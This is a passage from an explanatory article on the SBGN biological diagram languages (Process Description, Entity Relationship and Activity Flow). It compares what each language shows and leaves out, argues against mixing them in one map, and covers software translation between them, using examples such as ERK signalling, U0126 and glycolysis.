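The count of 153 comes from three properties of the receptor that can each be on or off, its activity and its two phosphates. These give eight forms of a single receptor without the growth factor and eight with it. Two receptors can pair up in 36 ways if neither has the growth factor, 64 ways if one has it, and 36 ways if both do. The free growth factor brings the total to 153.

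The map is useful for exploring the effects of a change. If a mutation removed one of the phosphorylation sites, the number of kinds would fall from 153 to 45. Blocking the receptor's activation would leave only six, because the phosphates depend on activation. The arcs show which parts of the map each change switches off, but the reader has to work out the resulting forms because the map doesn't show them.

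ER is hard to read because so much depends on how the rules combine, not because it has too many symbols. Le Novère (2009), in *The Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, counts 21 symbols in ER and 32 in PD.

It can also be hard to tell what a missing arc means. ER makes what Sorokin and colleagues call an "open world" assumption, under which authors don't have to describe the whole system. Under the same assumption, properties are independent unless an influence connects them. A missing arc could therefore mean that a biologist tested for an effect and found none, that nobody has looked, or that the author left the arc out to save space.

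An Entity Relationship map also can't always show whether several rules involving the same protein apply to the same molecule or to different ones. The labels "cis" and "trans" cover only some cases, and the specification leaves a general solution to a later level.

### Creation, destruction and movement

Molecules that appear, disappear or move are also hard to represent in ER, which treats existence and location as state variables. An author shows a cell making a protein by assigning the value "true" to the protein's existence, and shows the cell destroying it by assigning "false".

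An Entity Relationship (ER) map has no compartments, so the nucleus is a possible value of a protein's location. In the dictionary of SBGN Bricks, the ER version of transport shows one protein stimulating the assignment of "nucleus" to another protein's location. According to the dictionary's description, this shows the stimulating protein's influence on where the other one is, but not the movement itself.

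To show a phosphatase removing a phosphate, the FAQs suggest adding a second value, "noP", and having the phosphatase stimulate its assignment. They call it slightly misleading to draw the phosphatase as an inhibitor of phosphorylation, because preventing a phosphate from attaching is different from removing one. A map that shows both addition and removal at n sites has 2n values to assign, which is still far fewer than the number of processes in PD.

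The hardest case for ER is an ordinary chemical reaction, because the independence of relationships that makes ER compact gives the wrong meaning there. Suppose C turns A into B, and we draw this with two stimulation arcs from C, one to the assignment of "false" to A's existence and one to the assignment of "true" to B's. Since the two relationships are independent, C could create B without removing A, or remove A without creating B.

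Version 2 of the specification added a split arc to solve this problem. A single influence leaves C and divides into two branches, one for each assignment, to show that C stimulates the removal of A and the creation of B at the same time. An arc can have any number of branches, and the branches can be different types of influence. The specification also gives the example of small proteins that work as switches, which are off when bound to a molecule called GDP and on when bound to one called GTP. A second protein helps them exchange GDP for GTP, and the split arc shows the loss of one and the gain of the other as a single event.

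The split arc works by giving up independence where the biology requires events to happen together. PD draws the same reaction as a single process node, with one pool going in and another coming out. ER therefore has no advantage for metabolism, which consists mostly of reactions like this, and the Bricks dictionary lists ER as "not applicable" to it. ER also has nowhere to write how many molecules take part in a reaction, such as how many ions the sodium-potassium pump moves. It allows such numbers on interactions, but not on influences.

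The same problem affects some of the ready-made pieces in the dictionary. The ER version of a complex coming apart shows the complex stimulating the existence of its two components. It includes no assignment that removes the complex, so under a strict reading the complex could remain after its components appear. Authors can avoid this by drawing the complex as an ordinary interaction, which ER already treats as reversible, instead of as a separate entity.

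### Rules that a computer can run

Rule-based modelling languages avoid the explosion in much the same way as ER, but a computer can run them. The best known are BioNetGen and Kappa. A modeller writes rules for how molecules bind and change, and software uses the rules to simulate the system.

Sekar, Tapia and Faeder (2017), in *Automated visualization of rule-based models*, give an example of an enzyme and a target protein with two phosphorylation sites. The model needs only three rules:

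- The enzyme and the target can bind and separate.
- If they are bound, the target's first site can gain a phosphate.
- If they are bound, the target's second site can gain a phosphate.

The binding rule leaves out the phosphates, so it applies whether or not they are there. Modellers call this principle "don't care, don't write". Written out in full, the three rules give nine kinds of molecule and complex and 12 one-way reactions. The nine are the free enzyme and the target's four forms, each either free or bound. An ER map of the same system would need one interaction, two assignments and two necessary stimulations.

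ER maps and BioNetGen rules handle change differently. A BioNetGen rule lists the molecules before a reaction on its left side and the molecules after it on its right. A rule that turns A into B therefore removes A automatically, without needing anything like a split arc. Rules also have rates, which ER influences lack.

ER maps have another disadvantage as pictures of these models. Sekar and colleagues point out that a person has to interpret the model to draw the map, so the map isn't tied to the version the computer runs. If the modeller changes a rule, the map can become out of date.

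Rules can describe systems that nobody could draw in PD. *Specification, annotation, visualization and simulation of a large rule-based model* covers a family of growth factor receptors. One of these receptors has 331,776 possible states even in a simplified version, and a pair of them in the full model has far more than a googol (a one followed by 100 zeros). Sekar and colleagues count 625 rules in the full model.

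*Multi-state Modeling of Biomolecules* separates the "specification problem" of describing a system with so many states from the "computation problem" of calculating what it does. ER helps only with the specification problem. Some simulators handle the computation problem by following individual molecules and applying rules to them, without listing all the possible states. *MCell4 with BioNetGen* uses this approach for a version of CaMKII with about 10¹⁴ states.

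A model with few rules compared to its number of states can still be hard to understand. Pedersen, Phillips and Plotkin (2015), in *A High-Level Language for Rule-Based Modelling*, note that Kappa offers little structure for organizing rules, which makes large models hard to read and maintain. Sekar and colleagues drew the 625 rules and the molecular features they involve as a graph with 930 nodes and 5,269 edges, then reduced it to 79 nodes and 144 edges by removing less important items and merging similar ones. For example, the smaller graph shows a generic receptor in place of the individual members of the receptor family.

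The modelling language closest to ER may be rxncon, short for "reaction-contingency". It keeps a list of possible reactions and a separate list of the conditions that affect them. *Network reconstruction and validation of the Snf1/AMPK pathway in baker's yeast* describes this as the same distinction ER makes. Combinations of states appear only where a condition needs them. In *A detailed molecular network map and model of the NLRP3 inflammasome*, for instance, one kinase can phosphorylate its target only if it is bound to a molecule in the membrane and either has phosphates at two particular sites or is activated by a drug. The model includes that combination but not all the other combinations of the kinase's states.

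According to the paper on *kboolnet*, a set of tools for checking rxncon models, this independence avoids the combinatorial explosion "often found in rule-based models". The explosion can arise because a rule has to include all of its conditions, so a reaction that works differently in several situations needs several rules. But Sekar and colleagues find that rxncon can express only some of the rules that BioNetGen and Kappa can.

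## What does an Activity Flow map leave out?

An Activity Flow (AF) map shows how biological activities affect each other, but it leaves out the forms a molecule can take, the reactions between those forms and the complexes that molecules join. Of the three SBGN languages, AF is the closest to the arrow diagrams in textbooks, but in AF each kind of arrow has a fixed meaning.

### Activities instead of molecules

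A node in an AF map stands for something that molecules do, not for the molecules themselves. A protein that does two things can have two nodes, and a complex of several proteins that does one thing can have one.

For example, the epidermal growth factor (EGF) receptor spans a cell's outer membrane. The part outside the cell binds the growth factor, and the receptor also works as a kinase, phosphorylating proteins inside the cell. In the 2015 version of AF by Mi and colleagues, which is still the current one on SBGN's *Specifications* page, the person drawing the map can use two nodes, one for binding and one for kinase activity, or a single node for the receptor's overall activity. Two nodes are more useful if a drug blocks the kinase but not the binding, because the drug's arc can then point to the kinase node.

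Every activity is a plain rectangle. A small shape on its border can show what the activity comes from, such as a circle for a simple chemical or a rounded rectangle for a protein, as in Process Description (PD). This shape can also carry the molecule's name, but the name is optional. Without it, a reader might not realize that two activities belong to the same protein.

AF has no state variables, so a protein with ten phosphorylation sites may need only one node, compared with 1,024 pools in PD. Compartments do add nodes, because the same activity in two compartments counts as two activities.

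As in PD, no arc can leave a phenotype. A draft of AF avoided this limit with a "process" node that could be both a cause and an effect, but people disagreed about it and the editors removed it. An author who wants to show what a phenotype causes has to draw the phenotype as an activity.

### Influences and operators

AF has four types of influence and four operators:

| Symbol | Appearance | Meaning |
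|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Empty arrowhead | The source raises the target's activity |
| Negative influence | Bar | The source lowers the target's activity |
| Unknown influence | Empty diamond | The effect is poorly understood, or too complex for the other symbols |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then an open arrowhead | The target can't be active without the source |
| AND | Circle labelled "AND" | The influence needs all of the sources |
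| OR | Circle labelled "OR" | Any one of the sources is enough |
| NOT | Circle labelled "NOT" | The source can't influence the target |
| Delay | Circle labelled "τ" | The influence takes effect later |

An activity can have only one necessary stimulation. If it had two, a reader couldn't tell whether the activity needs both sources or just one, so the author has to join the sources with an AND or an OR.

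The definition of NOT is a bit strange. Mi and colleagues define it to mean that the source has no influence at all, whereas in ordinary logic it would mean that the influence applies when the source is inactive.

Like an Entity Relationship (ER) map, an Activity Flow (AF) map doesn't show which of two opposing influences is stronger. AF also doesn't let an influence point to another influence, which ER does. The ER map of ERK shows the drug U0126 blocking MEK's effects on ERK in particular, whereas an AF map can only show the drug lowering MEK's activity.

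### ERK with three nodes

The AF map of the ERK example shows the activities of U0126, MEK and ERK. An arc ending in a bar runs from U0126 to MEK, and one ending in an empty arrowhead runs from MEK to ERK. More U0126 therefore means less MEK activity and, in turn, less ERK activity.

The PD map of the same example has 12 nodes (seven pools and five processes) and 15 arcs, even with ATP left out. The AF map has three nodes and two arcs, and it would stay that size even if ERK had ten phosphorylation sites. But the AF map doesn't show how many phosphates ERK can carry or whether MEK adds them in a fixed order.

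An AF map can also show something that a PD map leaves out, so it isn't always just a PD map with some information removed. *Assembling Disease Networks From Causal Interaction Resources* (Cesareni, Sacco and Perfetto, 2021) gives the example of PTPRJ, an enzyme that inactivates one type of ERK by removing a phosphate. An AF map shows this as a negative influence from PTPRJ to ERK. A PD map shows PTPRJ helping to turn one form of ERK into another, but the reader has to look at later reactions to work out that the new form is inactive.

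Mi and colleagues claim a similar advantage for Activity Flow in drawing a sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium ions into a nerve cell. They draw its gating (opening and closing) and its conductance (letting ions through) as separate activities. Both depend on a few amino acids in a particular three-dimensional arrangement, which they say neither PD nor ER can show. PD and ER can still show the channel opening, which *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways* (Touré, Le Novère and colleagues, 2018) draws in all three languages.

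### Five mechanisms behind one bar

The bar from U0126 to MEK means only that U0126 lowers MEK's activity. At least five mechanisms would give exactly the same arc:

| Mechanism | What the drug does |
|---|---|
| Sequestration | Ties up free MEK in a complex |
| Allosteric inhibition | Binds beside MEK's working sites and holds MEK in an inactive shape |
| Competition with ATP | Takes the place on MEK where ATP would bind |
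| Blocked activation | Stops other molecules from switching MEK on |
| Degradation | Makes the cell destroy MEK |

Some of these mechanisms can occur together. For example, U0126 could sequester MEK by binding at an allosteric site. The founders' PD map wouldn't distinguish this from binding elsewhere, because it shows the complex but not where the drug attaches.

Published accounts of how U0126 works differ. *A sensitive interactome-based approach to characterize drug activity in living human cells* (Kundlacz, Forcet and colleagues, 2026) describes its mechanism as allosteric. *U0126 Compound Triggers Thermogenic Differentiation in Preadipocytes via ERK-AMPK Signaling Axis* describes the drug as binding where ATP binds. A review called *U0126* reports that the drug suppresses MEK's activation instead of blocking its activity.

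The allosteric account seems the best supported, although the evidence is partly indirect. Researchers inferred it from similar drugs, which bind in a pocket next to the places where ATP and ERK bind. Kundlacz and colleagues also attached half of a fluorescent protein to ERK and the other half to MEK, so living cells glowed when ERK and MEK came together. U0126 reduced the glow by about 60%, which suggests it interferes with their contact.

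The AF map is correct under all three accounts. A biologist could have drawn it before anyone had studied the mechanism, and wouldn't need to change it now.

Degradation is hypothetical for U0126, but some other drugs do work that way. *Targeting Protein Kinases Degradation by PROTACs* describes MS432, which chemists built from an ordinary MEK inhibitor. MS432 makes cells destroy MEK and prevents ERK phosphorylation. If MS432 replaced U0126, the only change to the AF map would be the drug's name.

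But the difference could matter a lot to a patient. Frost, O'Connor and Ciulli explain in *Allosteric PROTACs* (2026) that blocking MEK sets off a feedback loop that increases the amount of phosphorylated MEK, and that destroying MEK might counteract this. Destroying MEK also stops anything else it does, such as helping to hold other proteins together. In one set of experiments they review, drugs that destroy MEK were worse than the original inhibitor at reducing ERK phosphorylation but better at stopping cancer cells from multiplying. Someone choosing between such drugs would need more information than the bar gives.

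### Direct and indirect influences

AF uses the same arcs for direct and indirect influences. MEK acts directly on ERK by attaching phosphates to it. The enzyme PI3K activates the protein AKT less directly. Touré and colleagues describe how PI3K converts one fatty molecule into another, which then binds to AKT. In AF, both cases can appear as an arrow from one activity to another.

Suppose an Activity Flow map has arrows from RAF to MEK, from MEK to ERK, and straight from RAF to ERK. The third arrow might be a separate route, or it might summarize the other two. This ambiguity can make it hard to predict what a drug will do. If the third arrow is a separate route, RAF could still activate ERK after U0126 had blocked MEK.

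Databases of influences between proteins have the same problem. Cesareni and colleagues had to filter out indirect influences before comparing four such databases, because only two of the four collected indirect influences.

Some other notations do make the distinction. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, has pathway models called GO-CAMs, which also connect activities. *Reactome and the Gene Ontology* lists the relations between these activities, including "directly negatively regulates" and the much vaguer "causally upstream of".

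AF also has no symbol for an influence that is probably positive. The diamond leaves the direction of the effect open, which is a different kind of uncertainty. LCSB's *SBGN*, a page for software developers, maps both "positive influence" and "unknown positive influence" in the drawing program CellDesigner to AF's ordinary positive influence.

### A feedback loop in brown fat

The main example in the AF specification involves three proteins in brown fat, a tissue that burns energy. PPARδ is a receptor that helps control which genes are active, PGC-1α promotes the activity of genes for burning energy, and Twist-1 inhibits PGC-1α.

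The map starts with a signal from nutrition or metabolism, which raises the activity of PPARδ. PPARδ is necessary to stimulate expression of the Twist-1 gene, in which the cell uses the gene to make the Twist-1 protein. This protein lowers the activity of PGC-1α. PGC-1α raises the activity of PPARδ and of some unspecified proteins that also control genes. An OR operator shows that either PPARδ or these other proteins can activate the genes for burning energy.

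The feedback loop runs from PPARδ to the Twist-1 gene, the Twist-1 protein, PGC-1α and back to PPARδ. A reader can tell what kind of feedback it is by counting the negative influences, and here the only one is from Twist-1 to PGC-1α. An odd number means the loop opposes a change, so extra PPARδ activity leads to more Twist-1, less PGC-1α activity and then less PPARδ activity. An even number would mean the loop reinforces the change. This method doesn't require knowing the chemistry, but it fails if the loop contains an unknown influence.

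Biologists do know some of the chemistry. *A tale with a Twist*, a review of research on Twist-1, explains that Twist-1 binds to PGC-1α at the genes that PGC-1α controls. Twist-1 also brings in the enzyme HDAC5, which reduces the expression of those genes. The AF map leaves out these details, which aren't needed to find the feedback loop.

However, the review also reports that PPARδ increases Twist-1 expression when activated but doesn't affect the basal level, which is the level without that activation. If so, the map's necessary stimulation is too strong, because it implies that Twist-1 wouldn't be expressed without PPARδ activity. An ordinary positive influence would fit better. Although AF leaves out the mechanism, its symbols are still precise enough that an author can choose the wrong one.

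The single node for PGC-1α also doesn't distinguish the full-length protein from a shorter version that cells make, NT-PGC-1α. *Transcriptional Activity of PGC-1α and NT-PGC-1α Is Differentially Regulated by Twist-1* reports that Twist-1 suppresses the effect of the full-length version on several genes but not the effect of the shorter one. A reader who takes the node to cover both versions would wrongly predict that Twist-1 suppresses both. The map's author could fix this by adding a second node, without adding any biochemical detail.

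### When to leave out the mechanism

The most obvious reason to leave out a mechanism is that nobody knows it. This is common with perturbation experiments, in which biologists change one thing, for example by removing a gene or adding a drug, and measure what else changes. The results can show that one activity affects another, and in which direction, without showing the steps between.

In *Twist-1 is a PPARdelta-inducible, negative-feedback regulator of PGC-1alpha*, part of the research behind the brown fat example, Pan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2009) found that mice with extra Twist-1 in their fat tissue were prone to obesity on a high-fat diet, while mice missing one copy of the gene resisted it. By themselves, these results support an arc from Twist-1 to obesity but provide no evidence about HDAC5. To draw them in PD, an author would have to guess at the reactions or fill the map with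 uncertain processes.

A known mechanism can also be irrelevant to the question. Touré and colleagues suggest that a biochemist will usually want the details of the reactions, while a cancer researcher may care more about the feedback loops in a certain type of cell. For the cancer researcher, "PI3K activates AKT" may be enough.

### Should an AF map stand alone?

Because an AF map's arcs are ambiguous, SBGN's founders wanted detailed PD and ER maps to accompany it whenever possible, and wanted people to use the AF map only for viewing. They also expected that software could often produce the AF map from the detailed ones. Mi and colleagues similarly say that anyone who knows the mechanism should describe it in PD or ER, though elsewhere in the specification they also allow a text note describing it on the AF map.

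Biologists mostly don't work this way. SBGN's founders observed that most published signalling diagrams were essentially AF diagrams and usually had no detailed map to go with them. Large databases use the same approach, though not always SBGN's symbols. *SIGNOR 2.0, the SIGnaling Network Open Resource 2.0* says that KEGG, a widely used collection of pathways, represents metabolism as reactions but signalling as activity flows. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that GO-CAMs also correspond to activity flows, and that there were 1,571 of them by July 2025.

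People also simulate these networks. Cesareni and colleagues describe how to turn them into Boolean models, in which each activity is either on or off and a computer calculates how the whole system behaves. Building one requires knowing which activities affect which, and in what direction, but not how.

The founders' rule therefore seems too strict for mapmakers who don't know the mechanism, since they have nothing to put in a detailed map. It makes more sense when the mechanism is known, because a reader can't recover it from the arcs. Even then, a full PD map may be more work than the author can manage, but recording the mechanism behind each arc would preserve some of the information. The SIGNOR database, for example, labels each influence with its effect and a mechanism, such as binding or phosphorylation (Lo Surdo, Iannuccelli and colleagues, 2022, *SIGNOR 3.0, the SIGnaling network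 open resource 3.0*). Such a label would distinguish phosphorylation from degradation, but it wouldn't show that MEK adds two phosphates to ERK or which one comes first.

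## Why may the three languages not be mixed in one map?

An SBGN map must use only one language because each language has its own symbols and rules for connecting them. A drawing that combines symbols from two languages follows neither set of rules. SBGN's founders also argued that merging the languages would make diagrams too crowded and their symbols unreliable.

### Where the rule comes from

Balci and colleagues define a Process Description (PD) map as a representation of a biological system in the PD language, and define Entity Relationship (ER) and Activity Flow (AF) maps in the same way. Their table of PD's grammar has a row for each type of arc and a column for each type of node. An S in a cell means the arc can start at that node, a T means it can end there, and an empty cell means it can't connect to the node. For example, a stimulation arc can start at a protein and end at a process,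 but can't end at a protein. The table has no row for an ER assignment and no column for an AF activity.

The ban on mixing follows from the definition of a map and from what the table leaves out. The current PD specification does not state it expressly. The founders came closer to stating it in 2009, when they asked whether the three types of diagram could become one, "at least in paper form", and answered no. But they were explaining how they had designed the languages, not instructing people who draw maps.

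Touré and colleagues advise authors to choose the language that suits their message, and don't mention mixing. They describe SBGN as a guide to how readers should interpret a drawing, not how authors should represent a system. So a biologist may mix the languages, but readers then can't rely on SBGN to interpret the drawing.

The contents of a PD submap must also be PD, so an author can't use a submap to put an AF map inside a PD map.

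### The founders' two arguments

Each SBGN language keeps its maps readable by leaving out some reactions and interactions. One of the founders' arguments against mixing the languages is that a merged language would bring these back, making its diagrams too crowded to read.

The last step of the argument is weak because authors don't have to draw everything a language can express. An author could combine three PD reactions with two AF influences and still have a small, readable map. The argument works better as a reason not to ask every biologist to learn a merged language. PD has 32 symbols and ER has 21, so a merged language could have up to 53 before adding AF.

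The other argument is about meaning. The founders gave it in only two sentences, but spelled out it goes roughly like this:

1. Each language rests on a different formal description of the biology.
2. A symbol gets its meaning from that description, so the same symbol can mean different things in different languages.
3. In a merged diagram, a reader couldn't reliably tell which meaning applied.

The founders' ranking of their design principles suggests that this argument should count for more. They put being consistent and unambiguous second, after freedom from intellectual property restrictions, and ranked keeping the number of symbols small lower.

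*Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* gives good support for the claim that the formal descriptions differ, explaining that the three languages suit different kinds of mathematical model. A protein in a chemical kinetics model has an amount, while an activity in a qualitative model may only be on or off. Anyone simulating a mixed map would first have to decide what an "on" activity does to the speed of a reaction.

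### Shared symbols

Several symbols appear in more than one language, with different meanings:

| Symbol | PD | ER | AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded rectangle | A pool of one large molecule in one state | A class of things of any type | A small mark on an activity's border, showing that it comes from a large molecule |
| Capsule on the border | The current value of a property | A property that can take values | Not used |
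| Filled black circle | Molecules bind to each other | The cases in which a relationship holds | Not used |
| Empty arrowhead | Speeds up a process | Makes a relationship stronger or more likely | Raises an activity |
| NOT | True if the input is false | The influence happens only without the source | The source has no influence |

Software, as well as people, can misread the rounded rectangle, because the PD and ER specifications give it the same code number in the Systems Biology Ontology, a standard vocabulary for biological models. Balci and colleagues call the term with that number "macromolecule", while Sorokin and colleagues call it "entity". An ER entity can be a single calcium ion, which is not a macromolecule.

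In PD, a stimulation arc can point at the black circle, to show that something speeds up the binding, but can't start from it. The reverse is true in ER. A reader of a mixed map might therefore be able to tell which language a circle belongs to from the direction of its stimulation arcs, if the author has followed both grammars.

The empty arrowhead means roughly "more" in all three languages, but what increases depends on where the arc ends. In PD, the effects of arcs on the same process multiply. If two molecules each triple the rate, the process goes nine times as fast with both. If the molecules act independently, the author should draw two processes, and the effects add. ER and AF influences have no rates to multiply.

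Shared symbols make the languages easier to learn but mixed maps harder to read. If the languages shared no symbols, a reader could at least tell which language each part of a map was in. So the argument about meaning depends partly on the founders' choice to share symbols.

### A mixed map of ERK

Suppose a biologist draws the phosphorylation of ERK's tyrosine in PD. The map has two rounded rectangles labelled ERK. The left one has two capsules, "Y" for the unphosphorylated tyrosine and "T" for the unphosphorylated threonine. A process leads from the left rectangle to the right one, where the capsules are "P@Y" and "T". A stimulation arc runs from MEK to the process.

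The biologist also knows that MEK phosphorylates the threonine and adds this as an ER rule to save space. The rule is an assignment of "P" to the "T" capsule on the left rectangle, with a stimulation arc from MEK.

Can ERK have both phosphates at once? The answer depends on how the reader interprets the left rectangle:

| | As a PD pool | As an ER entity |
|---|---|---|
| What the left rectangle stands for | ERK with both sites empty | All ERK |
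| Which ERK can gain a phosphate on the threonine | Only ERK with an empty tyrosine | Any ERK with an empty threonine |
| Forms of ERK that can exist | Three | Four |
| Can ERK have both phosphates? | No | Yes |

In the PD reading, a molecule that gains a phosphate on its tyrosine moves to the pool on the right, where the rule about the threonine doesn't apply. In the ER reading, the rule applies to every ERK molecule, including those with a phosphate on the tyrosine. An experiment that found ERK with both phosphates would contradict the map in the PD reading but agree with it in the ER reading.

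The whole drawing can't be read in either language, because PD has no meaning for a loose "P" with an arrow to a capsule, and ER has no process nodes. The second rectangle doesn't show which language was intended, because Sorokin and colleagues allow an ER author to draw the phosphorylated form of a protein as a separate entity.

The capsules contain one small clue. An example in the latest PD specification puts an @ sign before the name of a site with no value, so a strict PD author would write "@Y" instead of "Y". But a reader could easily miss a single character or mistake it for a style choice.

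Adding AF to the map causes a different problem. Suppose the biologist draws a stimulation arc from MEK's rectangle to one of ERK's. In PD, the arc should point to a process, but this one points to a pool of ERK. It could mean that MEK increases the amount of ERK, or that it makes the existing ERK more active. If the drug U0126 then blocks MEK, the cell has less ERK under the first reading, while under the second it has the same amount but the ERK is less active.

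### What software does

Some software does allow mixed maps. Newt, a free web-based editor (Balci, Siper and colleagues, 2020), has separate palettes of symbols for PD, AF and the Simple Interaction Format, a simpler format for networks. Users can combine these symbols in a "hybrid" map, but they lose Newt's validation checks.

Newt can check an ordinary PD map against SBGN's rules, show the user the errors one by one and sometimes suggest a fix. For example, it can detect a dissociation with two consumption arcs, which is wrong because only one complex can dissociate at a time.

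The ERK example suggests a reason why hybrid maps lose these checks, though Balci, Siper and colleagues don't explain it. An arrow from one protein's node to another's is an error in PD, but AF allows an arrow from one activity to another. In a hybrid map, the program can't distinguish a mistake from a switch of language. Similarly, all PD nodes for the same protein must have the same state variables, but AF nodes have none.

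Newt has no ER palette, so a user couldn't build the mixed map of ERK with it. The paper also describes checking SBGN's rules only for PD maps, so someone who adds AF arrows to a PD map may lose more than someone who adds PD elements to an AF map. The paper doesn't report how many people make hybrid maps or whether readers understand them.

SBGN-ED, another editor, supports all three languages, according to the sbgnbricks wiki's list of drawing tools. It can also validate maps. Because the three grammars differ, it has to check each map against the rules for that map's language.

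Programs exchange maps in a file format called SBGN-ML, which stores the shapes and positions of the symbols. *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology* lists 0.3 as the current version. An SBGN-ML file specifies a language for the whole map, not for each symbol, so it has no standard way to record that one rectangle in a map is a PD pool and another is an ER entity.

### When an author knows some steps better than others

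Biologists often know part of a mechanism in detail and the rest only roughly. For instance, they might know how MEK phosphorylates ERK, but know about a later effect only from an experiment that removed a gene. A mixed map could show each part in as much detail as the evidence supports.

PD can already show quite a lot of rough knowledge. It has symbols for omitted and uncertain processes, an ellipse for a molecule of unknown type, and a diamond for an effect of unknown direction. Like ER, it also has a symbol for an outside influence, which can be hard to define precisely, such as a mutation or an experimental setup.

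Touré and colleagues use these symbols to draw ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, at four levels of detail in PD. The vaguest version has only ellipses and an effect of unknown direction. In the next, a large molecule called ATP synthase stimulates a reaction that turns ADP and phosphate into ATP. The most detailed version shows an identified complex catalysing the reaction. According to the sbgnbricks wiki, a PD map can be drawn in less detail to keep it clear or to avoid going beyond the available data.

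However, every PD process except a phenotype needs something going in and something coming out. Suppose an experiment shows that removing a gene lowers the activity of PGC-1α, the protein from the brown fat example. In PD, the author could draw this as an active pool and an inactive pool with a process between them. But the experiment may not show that PGC-1α has these two forms, because removing the gene might instead change how much of the protein the cell makes. In AF, the author can draw an arrow without choosing between these explanations.

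PD's symbols for rough knowledge work well when the author knows that one thing turns into another, but less well when the author knows only that one thing affects another. In the second case, the author can draw everything in AF and lose the detail, guess at some pools in PD, or make two maps and link them. Linking two maps seems best, but it takes more work, and the reader has to connect them.

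### Would a legend solve the problem?

An author could also give each language's symbols a distinct look and explain them in a legend. Colour alone wouldn't be enough, since it has no meaning under SBGN's rules, but different shapes or labels might be.

A mixed map that needed a legend would sacrifice one of PD's aims. Schreiber and Czauderna say its designers wanted people to read a map quickly without a legend. The founders also objected to authors inventing their own symbols, because readers then have to look up the meaning elsewhere. These drawbacks are real but don't seem decisive, since readers manage with the legends in many published diagrams.

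A bigger problem is that a legend only explains individual symbols, while a mixed map also needs rules for how the languages connect. If a map has four PD pools of ERK and an AF node for ERK's activity, readers need to know which pools count as active. If it has a process for one form of ERK and a rule for all ERK, they need to know whether the rule includes that process or adds another one.

Something similar can happen within PD when an author uses the equivalence operator. In an example by Balci and colleagues, the operator groups two related proteins, ERK1 and ERK2, under the general name MAPK. The map shows the phosphorylation of MAPK and of ERK1 separately, so it contains the same reaction twice.

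Balci and colleagues propose three rules to prevent such mistakes. They also suggest a test in which software would replace each general process with the specific ones it stands for, then check for repeats.

This example supports the founders' worry about meaning, since an ER entity next to a PD pool also combines the general with the specific. But it shows that people can write rules for handling the problem. With enough such rules, mixed maps could probably be unambiguous, although the result would in effect be a fourth SBGN language. The founders gave good reasons to expect this to be difficult, but they didn't show that it was impossible.

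### The comparison with engineering

The founders defended having three languages by pointing to electronics and the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which both have several types of diagram. But people can mix the types in both fields. Electronics engineers often draw a chip as a plain box in the middle of a detailed circuit diagram. The UML standard doesn't strictly enforce the boundaries between its diagram types, and software designers can put a diagram of a component's states inside a diagram of a program's structure.

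Mixing works in these cases because the parts of the diagram have something in common. The wires going into the box carry the same electrical signals as the wires in the rest of the circuit. In UML, the diagrams are views of one model of the program, so a component has the same definition wherever it appears.

A PD submap is much like the chip, because its handles connect to the same pools inside and outside. SBGN has no such connection between its languages. They may be projections of the same information, as described on SBGN's website, but the standard defines only the projections and no shared model of that information. Such a model would have to specify, for example, which PD pools belong to an ER entity called ERK, and which of them contribute to an AF activity with the same name. Without one, it is safer to keep the languages in separate maps, even if some authors have to draw the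 same mechanism twice.

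## Can a map in one language be translated into another?

Software can translate a Process Description (PD) map into an Activity Flow (AF) map, so an author who wants both doesn't have to draw the mechanism twice. The translation loses information, so it can't be reversed. It also needs information that the PD map may not contain, especially which forms of a protein are active. Expanding an Entity Relationship (ER) map into PD, by contrast, adds many symbols but few facts.

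### Nodes, arcs and repairs

In *Translation of SBGN maps* (2013), Torsten Vogt, Tobias Czauderna and Falk Schreiber describe a way to turn PD maps into AF maps, which they added to the editor SBGN-ED. The program translates the nodes, then the arcs, and then repairs anything that breaks AF's rules.

Each entity pool becomes an activity, and the pool's shape becomes the small mark on the activity's border. If several pools have the same name but different states, the user can merge them into one activity or keep them separate by adding the states to their names. The four forms of ERK could become one node or four. A complex keeps its label or, if it has none, is labelled with the joined names of its parts. The empty set disappears because AF represents activities instead of material.

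The user also has to decide what to do with clones. The program can merge them into one node, delete them (which is useful for molecules like ATP), or number them. Numbering breaks AF's grammar, so the user has to relabel the clones afterwards.

The program copies symbols that exist in both languages, such as compartments, phenotypes and the logical operators. Copying NOT is risky because its meaning differs between the two languages in the current specifications, although Vogt and colleagues treat it as the same.

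Arcs are harder to translate, because nearly every arc in PD starts or ends at a process and AF has no processes. The program has to replace each process with direct arcs between the things around it. For an enzyme, this can mean an arc to what the reaction makes, an arc to what it uses up, or both. The paper recommends these choices:

| Arc in PD | Influence on what the process uses up | Influence on what the process makes |
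|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stimulation | Unknown or negative | Positive |
| Catalysis | Unknown or negative | Positive, or sometimes necessary stimulation |
| Inhibition | Unknown or positive | Negative |
| Necessary stimulation | Unknown or negative | Necessary stimulation |

Catalysis has two options on the right because most reactions in a cell hardly happen without their enzyme. A necessary stimulation shows that the enzyme is needed, but this can be wrong if two different enzymes make the same product, since the cell could then lose either one and still make it. A positive influence is less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the enzyme is needed.

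The repairs mostly concern logical operators. Suppose an AND operator in a PD map controls a process with two products. The translation needs an arc from the operator to each product, but an operator in AF can have only one outgoing arc, so the program makes a second copy of the AND with the same inputs. If the user has deleted so many nodes that an AND or OR has only one input left, the program removes the operator and connects its input directly to its target.

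### Four AF maps of the same reactions

Vogt and colleagues offer four templates so that users don't have to set every option. They apply all four to a PD map of glycolysis, the chain of reactions by which cells break down sugar, and get four different AF maps.

The first two reactions are enough to show the difference. The enzyme hexokinase turns glucose into glucose-6-phosphate (G6P), using a phosphate from ATP. An isomerase, an enzyme that rearranges a molecule's atoms, then turns G6P into fructose-6-phosphate (F6P), and this reaction is reversible. Leaving out ATP and ADP, the templates' rules give:

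| Template | What it keeps | Result for the two reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activities | Effects of enzymes on metabolites | Hexokinase raises G6P and has an unknown influence on glucose; the isomerase raises both G6P and F6P |
| Metabolite activities | Flow of material | Glucose leads to G6P, which is linked to F6P |
| Combined activities | Both of these | Glucose AND hexokinase lead to G6P; G6P AND the isomerase lead to F6P |
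| Simple enzyme activities | Effects of enzymes on each other | Hexokinase influences the isomerase |

(Metabolites are the small molecules that these reactions convert. The combined template also needs an AND for the reverse reaction.)

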